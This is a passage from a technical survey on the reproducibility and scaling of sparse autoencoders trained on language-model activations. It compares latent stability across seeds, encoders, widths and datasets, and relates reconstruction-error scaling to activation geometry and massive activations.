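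Reliability also depends on the kind of feature. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write explanations for the latents. Unreliable latents mostly responded to the surface form of words, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while reliable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. Among latents with reasonably good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unreliable latents and 11 per cent of those for reliable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone with 88 per cent accuracy, though on only 100 test cases. A designer might therefore be more confident in predicting a latent for "no longer" than one for words that begin with "Tro".

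The unreliable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, making the unreliable sets four times as large because unreliable latents fire less often. Removing the reliable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. This helps explain how two SAEs can work about equally well with different dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

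### The same region, different directions

A latent that appears in only some runs may still reflect real structure, because different runs can find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of their 100 features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds learned the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs kept finding roughly the same plane.

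In GPT-2, the directions of unreliable latents also occupied similar subspaces from run to run. A classifier trained to recognise unreliable latents by their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. One could therefore predict roughly where the unreliable latents will lie without predicting the latents themselves. But by the paper's measure, the unreliable directions effectively spread over 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the reliable ones. Knowing this region narrows the search far less than knowing the plane in the artificial example.

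Training on more data does not make every latent reliable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unreliable latents first fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Combining runs can produce a more repeatable dictionary. The same team collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a short period of further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

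### Encoders and consistency scores

The choice of encoder strongly affects repeatability. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2.

| Encoder | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents in almost every run | Latents in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
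| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAE was by far the most repeatable but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU was more repeatable than TopK at the same explained variance, although it used more active latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less repeatable because its output jumps when one latent displaces another from the top $k$, so training can get stuck in more places.

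Song and colleagues are more optimistic about TopK. They report an average cosine between paired latents of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, using the same measure as in their comparison of runs on artificial data. This score is an average similarity, so it can differ from the share of features that two runs have in common. For example, if matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.95 and unmatched pairs 0.40, a score of 0.80 would mean that 73 per cent of pairs matched. They also report that higher scores go with more similar explanations, so the score reflects meaning to some extent.

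A wrong dictionary could also appear in every run. L1 SAEs may be an example. They were the more repeatable type here, but they matched the known features in Song and colleagues' artificial data much less well than TopK SAEs did. Such a dictionary would still help a designer predict which latents will appear, but it would be misleading as a guide to which features the model has.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "stability" to describe whether the directions within one dictionary are distinct enough to tell apart. Its near-perfect stability scores are therefore no evidence that a second run would learn the same directions.

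### New latents and refinements in larger SAEs

How well a small SAE can predict the contents of a larger one depends on what the larger one's extra latents do. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by transferring latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some of the latents added information that the small SAE lacked, while others were refinements that could replace latents it already had. They concluded that no single width gives the definitive set of features.

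In the larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the San Francisco latents are refinements of latents in smaller SAEs, while the earthquake latents are new. From the smallest SAE, a designer might expect a larger one to have latents about San Francisco, but would have no hint of the earthquake latents.

Peng and colleagues tested the opposite expectation, that many latents of a small SAE reappear in every larger one. This expectation follows from their recovery principle, which says that SAEs learn the most common features first. They trained nine SAEs, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on each of two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The data were 90 million texts from 13 datasets.

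A latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents counted as persistent only if it had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matches were one-to-one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the latents' directions. The share that persisted was 72.6 per cent for the Google model and 69.4 per cent for the Nvidia model. Matching by activations instead, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist.

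The latents that do not persist may be mixtures of several concepts. One latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the largest SAE, each of these had its own latent. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones. This differs from ordinary clustering, where adding clusters makes all of them smaller.

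### Do these results conflict?

The persistence rate of 70 per cent and the shared fraction of 30 per cent are compatible because they describe different sets of latents. About 3,000 latents persist from the SAE with 4,096, equal to 2.3 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE. Paulo and Belrose counted every latent in a wide SAE, including the rare ones. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents and a shared fraction of 30 per cent share about 39,000 features, enough to include the 3,000 persistent ones. Both results are consistent with a reliable core of common features and a large, less reliable remainder.

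The number of reliable features can also grow while their share falls. The table gives the shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for TopK SAEs of two widths, along with counts calculated from those shares.

| Model and layer | Reliable latents out of 16,384 | Reliable latents out of 65,536 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 7,300 (45%) | 28,300 (43%) | 3.9-fold |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 9,200 (56%) | 31,600 (48%) | 3.4-fold |
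| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 11,200 (68%) | 33,400 (51%) | 3.0-fold |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 (51%) | 20,700 (32%) | 2.5-fold |

In all four cases, the wider SAE had many more reproducible features. But some of this increase may come from splitting, since a broad feature that always splits the same way would contribute several reproducible latents.

Matching latents by cosine similarity may make persistence look somewhat higher than it is. For example, a small SAE might have an "animal" latent, while a larger one merges "animal" and "dog" in equal parts into a single direction. If the two features are perpendicular, the cosine between the latents is 0.71, which just passes the cut-off. But the merged latent fires only on dogs. If a fifth of all animals are dogs, as in the earlier example, the correlation between the two latents' on-off activity would be about 0.43, well below the cut-off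 for activations. Such cases may partly explain why persistence is lower when measured by activation, especially for the Google model. They cannot account for most of the persistence, because at least 60 per cent of latents also passed the activation test.

SAEs trained from the same seed may agree more than SAEs trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another study found such good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

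The sparsity setting does not explain the persistence either. Peng and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the comparison with $k$ fixed at 128. Sparsity matters more for splitting, as the next test shows.

The difference between embedding models and language models is harder to dismiss. The seed studies used a vector for each token, while an embedding model represents a whole text with one vector. Latents for word fragments, which were unreliable in GPT-2, may matter less in a representation of a whole text. Peng and colleagues suggest studying the internal layers of language models next. Until someone runs the persistence test there, the 70 per cent figure is not a sound basis for forecasting what will survive in an SAE on a language model.

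### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues also tested whether large SAEs recover both broad and narrow features, using three labelled hierarchies of places, biological species, and the first letters of words. For each label, they chose the latent and activation threshold with the best F1 score on one part of the data, then measured F1 on another part. At every level of the hierarchies, average scores were highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

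The letter "a" is an example of what can happen in between. For each word beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fires in three SAEs on the Google model.

| Latents | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each includes part of the "a" direction, so the "a" latent misses most of those words. The largest SAE still has the separate latents, but its "a" latent fires on nearly all the words again. Comparing only the two smaller SAEs would wrongly suggest that the broad feature was disappearing for good.

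This is the dip described earlier, which disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same $k$ as the largest. If Peng and colleagues are right that the sparsity penalty was also too strong in the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a weaker penalty would have kept a general San Francisco latent alongside the ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Nobody appears to have retrained those SAEs to check.

In the seed studies, TopK SAEs became less repeatable as $k$ increased. Choosing $k$ only for repeatability would therefore mean choosing a low value, which risks merging parent features with their children.

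Peng and colleagues recovered word beginnings very well, although features of this kind were among the least reliable in GPT-2. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because an SAE can have a good latent for "ap" in one run but not in the next, and the hierarchy test did not compare seeds.

### Changing the training data

The training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five sets of text: the full collection, its Wikipedia-based datasets, its other datasets, and two random groups of its datasets. Depending on the pair of SAEs compared, 26 to 59 per cent of the latents matched at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Comparing activations gave a similar range of 22 to 61 per cent.

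The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of the PCA directions matched across collections, and the median was 1 per cent, so the SAE matches are not an automatic result of similar data. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat. When the data vary about equally along two directions, any rotated pair describes them equally well, so a small change in the data can rotate the PCA directions a lot.

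The collections also overlap, since the full collection contains the other four. Only two of the ten possible pairs are separate by design: Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia, and the two random groups. The lower part of the range may therefore be the better guide for completely new text. Without knowing how much two SAEs with different seeds share on the same collection, one cannot tell how many of the mismatches come from the data and how many from chance.

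Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. A designer can therefore count concepts in two bodies of text to see which features are likely to carry over. The threshold rule from Claude 3 Sonnet implies the same, since it depends on how often a concept appears in the SAE's own training text.

*SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) examines the direction that makes a small Qwen chat model refuse requests. SAEs trained on chat conversations represented this direction with fewer, more interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the Pile, a general text collection. Frequency is a plausible explanation, since refusals are presumably much more common in chatbot conversations than in books and web pages. However, chat text also differs in format and could put the model in a different state.

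*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that some external text lies outside what the studied model has learned. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of the paper, training SAEs on text generated by the model itself made them agree better across seeds. The choice of training text, as well as the encoder, can therefore affect repeatability.

Much less carries over from one model to another. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs on the Google and Nvidia models by correlating the latents' activations on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8 per cent) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) at 0.5. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* treats such matches as evidence that different models share features. The matches include latents for quite specific topics, such as mechanical bearings and milkvetch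 plants. But a list of one model's latents would predict the other's poorly.

### SAEs on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, so it is a useful control for claims about learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that SAEs trained on such networks can still produce latents with plausible automatic explanations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activation vectors. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word, and the explanation "fires on this word" will be correct.

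Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with a random version of GPT-2. Explanation scores could again be high, so repeatability across seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one here better than explanation scores did. The trained model kept a large group of reliable latents over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, while few of the random model's latents reappeared across seeds.

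A count of interpretable latents can show how many latents have describable activations, but not how many features the model has learned. Even for the trained GPT-2, about 1,000 latents in a single SAE had explanation scores above 0.7 but reappeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the other runs. About 6,500 had equally good explanations and reappeared in at least 95 per cent. A forecast of "interpretable latents" would include both groups, although only the second is likely to reappear in a new run.

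Individual examples can be just as misleading. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher with only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt that the feature would appear in another.

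Labels that do not depend on the latents are a better check than subtracting the number of interpretable latents in a random network from the number in a trained one. A trained model also has to represent individual words, so subtraction would remove some latents that correspond to features it really uses. The chess experiment described earlier clearly separated the trained model from the random one because the researchers chose the properties from the rules of the game before looking at any latent.

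## Activation geometry and reconstruction error

Researchers can measure reconstruction error without deciding what counts as a feature. The error also changes smoothly with the sparse autoencoder's width and sparsity setting, so they can forecast the error of a large run from smaller ones. Researchers have recently used the shape of a layer's activations to predict how quickly the error will fall as autoencoders trained on that layer get wider.

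### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling. They expressed the error as a fraction of what one would get by always predicting the average activation. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the error followed

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

The first term is the part of the error that more latents can remove. $A(k)$ sets its size, and the width exponent $\alpha(k)$ sets how fast it falls. $B(k)$ is the floor, the error that would remain at any width if the fitted curve continued forever. The fitted values were

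$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}k^{-0.085}.$$

At $k = 50$, $A$ is 1.68, $\alpha$ is 0.181 and $B$ is 0.19. Doubling the width multiplies the first term by $2^{-0.181} = 0.88$, a reduction of 12 per cent. The total error falls by a smaller percentage because the floor, $B$, does not change with width. Going from 131,072 to 262,144 latents lowers the fitted error from 0.390 to 0.366, or 6 per cent. Halving the first term would take about 46 times as many latents.

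A larger $k$ makes extra width more useful but hardly lowers the floor. Between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$, the exponent rises from 0.16 to 0.22 and the floor drops from 0.20 to 0.18. The law holds only while $k$ is far below the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

The remaining reconstruction error worsens the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

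The constants apply to one layer of one model. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their exponents were worse. Peter and Søgaard fitted an extended version of the law to TopK SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. It fitted well, but its floor at $k = 50$ is about 0.07 instead of 0.19. Three widths are also weak evidence of where a curve will level off.

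Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a floor on reconstruction error. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. When SAEs were trained on random noise, doubling their width removed less than 3 per cent of the error (a width exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small). Another possible explanation is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which are hard to reconstruct from a few directions.

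### Measuring the shape of a layer

Zaher and colleagues tested this second idea in *The Geometric Wall* by evaluating 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they fitted a width exponent and measured the geometry of 50,000 activation vectors. They used separate text to measure geometry and error.

They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is typically $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the first, which is twice as far on a line but only about 3.5 per cent farther in 20 dimensions. At the six layers they studied most closely, the estimates were roughly 15 to 26, although the activation vectors have 2,304 or 3,584 numbers.

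To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat surface to the 30 nearest neighbours of a vector, using a surface whose dimension was about equal to the intrinsic dimension. They recorded the share of variance that the surface left unexplained, then repeated the fit with 200 neighbours. This share stays about the same if the activations lie flat and rises in the larger neighbourhood if they bend, so the increase is the measure of curvature.

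This measure would also be positive for flat sheets that meet at an angle, which sparse sums of features could produce as different features switch on. "Curvature" here therefore means any departure from local flatness that grows with distance, not just bending.

### Predicting the width exponent

Layers with higher curvature had lower exponents, so extra latents reduced their reconstruction error less. Among three layers of Gemma-2-2B, the exponent at $k = 50$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Doubling the width would cut the error by 8 per cent at an exponent of 0.12 and by 15 per cent at 0.23.

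Zaher and colleagues scored their predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average exponent, and negative for worse ones. When they left out one layer at a time, predictions from curvature alone scored 0.87 for the 9B model and 0.98 for the 2B model. This is a lenient test because neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent.

In a harder test, they left out a quarter of the layers as one continuous block, along with the layer on either side.

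| Predictor | $R^2$, Gemma-2-2B | $R^2$, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in the network (cubic curve) | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The cubic curve was the best of the depth-only predictors in this test, but it is a weak baseline because predicting a missing block at either end of the network requires extending the curve beyond its data, which polynomials do badly. A more flexible depth curve fitted to all the layers accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation, and geometry could not predict the rest. Depth also could not predict the variation that geometry left unexplained. Copying the exponent from the same relative depth in the other model would be a stronger baseline, but the paper's comparison does not include it.

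The regression transferred well between the two models. With both predictors, a regression fitted on the 2B model gave an $R^2$ of 0.93 on the 9B model, and the reverse gave 0.985. These scores are almost as high as a regression fitted directly to the target model could achieve. Based on the published fit statistics, the typical miss on the 9B model was about 0.03, which would make the predicted reconstruction error about 6 per cent off for an SAE eight times as wide.

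The accuracy is impressive, but the two models belong to one family and their SAEs were trained with the same recipe. A slope also doesn't show where the curve starts. Zaher and colleagues therefore ran another regression that predicted each SAE's error directly from width, sparsity and geometry, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 for the 2B model and 0.93 for the 9B model. Some of that accuracy must come from width and sparsity, which affect the error in every layer.

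### Separating dimension from curvature

In Gemma, dimension and curvature are strongly correlated across layers, so a regression cannot separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions and varied intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. Intrinsic dimension ranged from 4 to 16, and 13 of the manifolds were exactly flat. They trained TopK SAEs on each manifold with $k = 32$ and five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule throughout.

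Dimension mainly determined how quickly the error fell with width. On its own, it accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the rate, compared with 9 per cent for curvature. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width, accounting for 51 per cent of the variation, compared with 23 per cent for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

These figures cover the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. A surface of dimension $d$ can bend into up to $d(d+1)/2$ directions beyond its own $d$. The total is 27 for $d = 6$, which 32 active latents can cover, but 35 for $d = 7$, so some of the curvature can go unrepresented. At the Gemma layers with dimensions of 15 or more, the total is at least 135, well above $k = 50$.

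The experiment makes the Gemma result harder to interpret, because dimension controlled the rate in the artificial data but curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent in Gemma. Zaher and colleagues attribute this difference to their fit, which gives too low an exponent if there is a floor. Most layers had SAEs of only two common widths, which is too few to estimate a floor.

Suppose the error at 16,000 latents is 0.30, of which 0.20 is a floor and 0.10 falls with width as a power law with exponent 0.39. At four times the width, the error is 0.258. A power law fitted to these two points without a floor has an exponent of only 0.11. At 64 times the original width, it predicts an error of 0.19, which is below the floor, while the true error would be 0.22.

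This seems to have happened in Gemma. At the three 2B layers with enough widths to fit a floor, the exponents were all between 0.38 and 0.40, although the simpler fit had given 0.23 to 0.12. The regression therefore seems to predict mainly how much the floor matters over the widths Google released, so it may work well within that range but mislead beyond it.

Because of the same problem, the agreement between the Gemma and GPT-4 exponents may be a coincidence. Five-sixths of the way through each Gemma model, the depth at which Gao and colleagues studied GPT-4, the exponent was within about 0.03 of their 0.181. But their fit included a floor, and fits with a floor at the three 2B layers gave exponents about twice as high.

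### Is there a real floor?

Curvature alone does not establish a nonzero floor on reconstruction error, as Shi and colleagues note. *The Geometric Wall* argues in an appendix that curvature leaves an error that no number of latents can remove at a fixed, small $k$, but Gao and colleagues' example of an infinitely wide SAE shows that this cannot be true in general. In its conclusion, *The Geometric Wall* is more careful and claims only that the error falls slowly over the widths anyone can train.

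Six Gemma layers, three per model, had sparse autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate the reconstruction error floor. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. Chance alone would produce this match in both models about once in 36 tries, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Too little training also raises the error of wide SAEs, which can be mistaken for an error floor. Google trained the SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. If the tokens needed grow with width as Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, the million-latent SAEs would have needed about 60 billion. Every layer had the same schedule, so undertraining cannot explain differences between layers unless curved layers also take longer to train.

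A designer can measure a layer's geometry before training any SAE on it, but the regression coefficients come from SAEs trained on other layers. For a new model family, someone would first have to train SAEs of at least two widths at a range of layers. Nobody has shown that coefficients from Gemma work on Llama or Qwen, or that coefficients from JumpReLU SAEs work for TopK SAEs.

### Which tokens an SAE reconstructs badly

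An average reconstruction error does not show which inputs an SAE reconstructs poorly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of 329 public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted linear regressions to predict each SAE's error from the original activation vector. Outside the first and last few layers, the regressions explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size between tokens. For the error vector itself, the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent.

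A likely reason is that features without a latent remain in the error, where a linear map can pick them out. The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as SAEs got wider, which fits this explanation. The unpredictable part hardly changed with width in the middle layers at fixed L0. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part had higher error and less interpretable latents. The unpredictable part therefore probably contains fewer ordinary features that a wider SAE could still learn. Replacing the encoder with a slower, step-by-step search for the active latents reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

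These regressions need an SAE's own errors, so they can't be run before it is trained. In a test more relevant to forecasting, the same researchers multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant and compared the result with a larger SAE's error. The match was close, though it weakened as the difference in width grew. A designer with one small SAE could therefore predict which tokens a much larger one would reconstruct badly, and a scaling law could supply the constant. Adding the size of the unpredictable part of the error improved the forecast only slightly, reducing the unexplained variation by up to 5 per cent.

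A token may have a large error because a rare concept lacks a latent, but also because many features are active at once or because the activations curve there, so a list of difficult tokens does not identify the missing features. A new latent for a rare word would also change the error on so few tokens that it would hardly affect the match between the two SAEs.

Later work on Gemma-2-9B supports the idea that the predictable part of the error contains missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs specialised in clinical text with the general Gemma Scope SAEs. The specialised SAEs left smaller errors, and a linear map could predict less of them. This fits the frequency rule, since medical concepts are much more common in clinical text. The exact percentages are hard to compare with other studies because, as Shi and colleagues point out, researchers use "dark matter" for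 several different measures of what an SAE leaves out.

### Equal error with different features

SAEs with the same reconstruction error can have different features. For example, suppose an activation vector is (10, 0, 0), and three training runs of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ learn different latents for it.

| Run | Latent directions | Strengths | Squared error | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
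| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 8.33 each | 0 | 16.7 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 8.33 each | 0 | 16.7 |

In the second and third runs, the sideways parts of the two latents cancel. All three runs reconstruct the vector exactly with at most two active latents, so their training loss is the same. Yet no latent has a cosine above 0.6 with any latent from another run. Adding an L1 penalty would give the first run the lowest loss, because it has the smallest sum of strengths.

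Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that a few activation values are so large that the first principal component holds 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. TopK SAEs often reconstruct this component from several latents that partly cancel each other, and each run uses a different set.

Such latents can look important because removing one from the second run leaves a reconstruction of (5, 6.67, 0) or (5, −6.67, 0), which is far from the input. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much their removal harmed the model's predictions and checked whether each of the top 50 had a match in other runs. The table gives the share with a match.

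| Model | Variance in the first component | TopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive link between importance and repeatability, which reverses only at the very top of the ranking. This is consistent with the earlier finding on GPT-2 that reliable latents, as a group, matter more to the reconstruction.

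In one experiment on GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The error outside the first component stayed at 0.139 to three decimal places, and the average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5. Different runs now produced nearly the same top latents, but the SAEs did not all converge on a single latent as in the first run of the example, since most of the top 50 still pointed only partly along the component.

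The large first component also lowers the reported error. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error. The SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component. This makes reported errors hard to compare between models. The width exponent is safer to compare, because multiplying every error by the same factor does not change it.

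An SAE can likewise rebuild a manifold from a few shared axes or tile it with many narrow latents, as in Michaud and colleagues' model. Intrinsic dimension alone does not determine how many latents either solution needs. A circle has one intrinsic dimension but lies in a plane, so it needs two axes. Bhalla and colleagues kept these two numbers separate when they designed their artificial manifolds. The problem can also affect a whole dictionary, as it did in Korznikov and colleagues' tests with known features.

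The share of variance in the first component is easy to measure before training. Across Delisle and Tan's ten models, it had a correlation of −0.93 with the share of top-50 latents that reappeared, so a high value is a warning sign for a TopK SAE. Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception because its large values occur mainly at the first token of a text. Excluding that position reduced the component's share from 97 to 3 per cent, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent.

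The warning applies to only a small part of the dictionary, since the latents that split the first component among them make up about 1 per cent of the alive latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 latents reappeared in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the share that reappeared stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so most of the disagreement between runs has some other cause.
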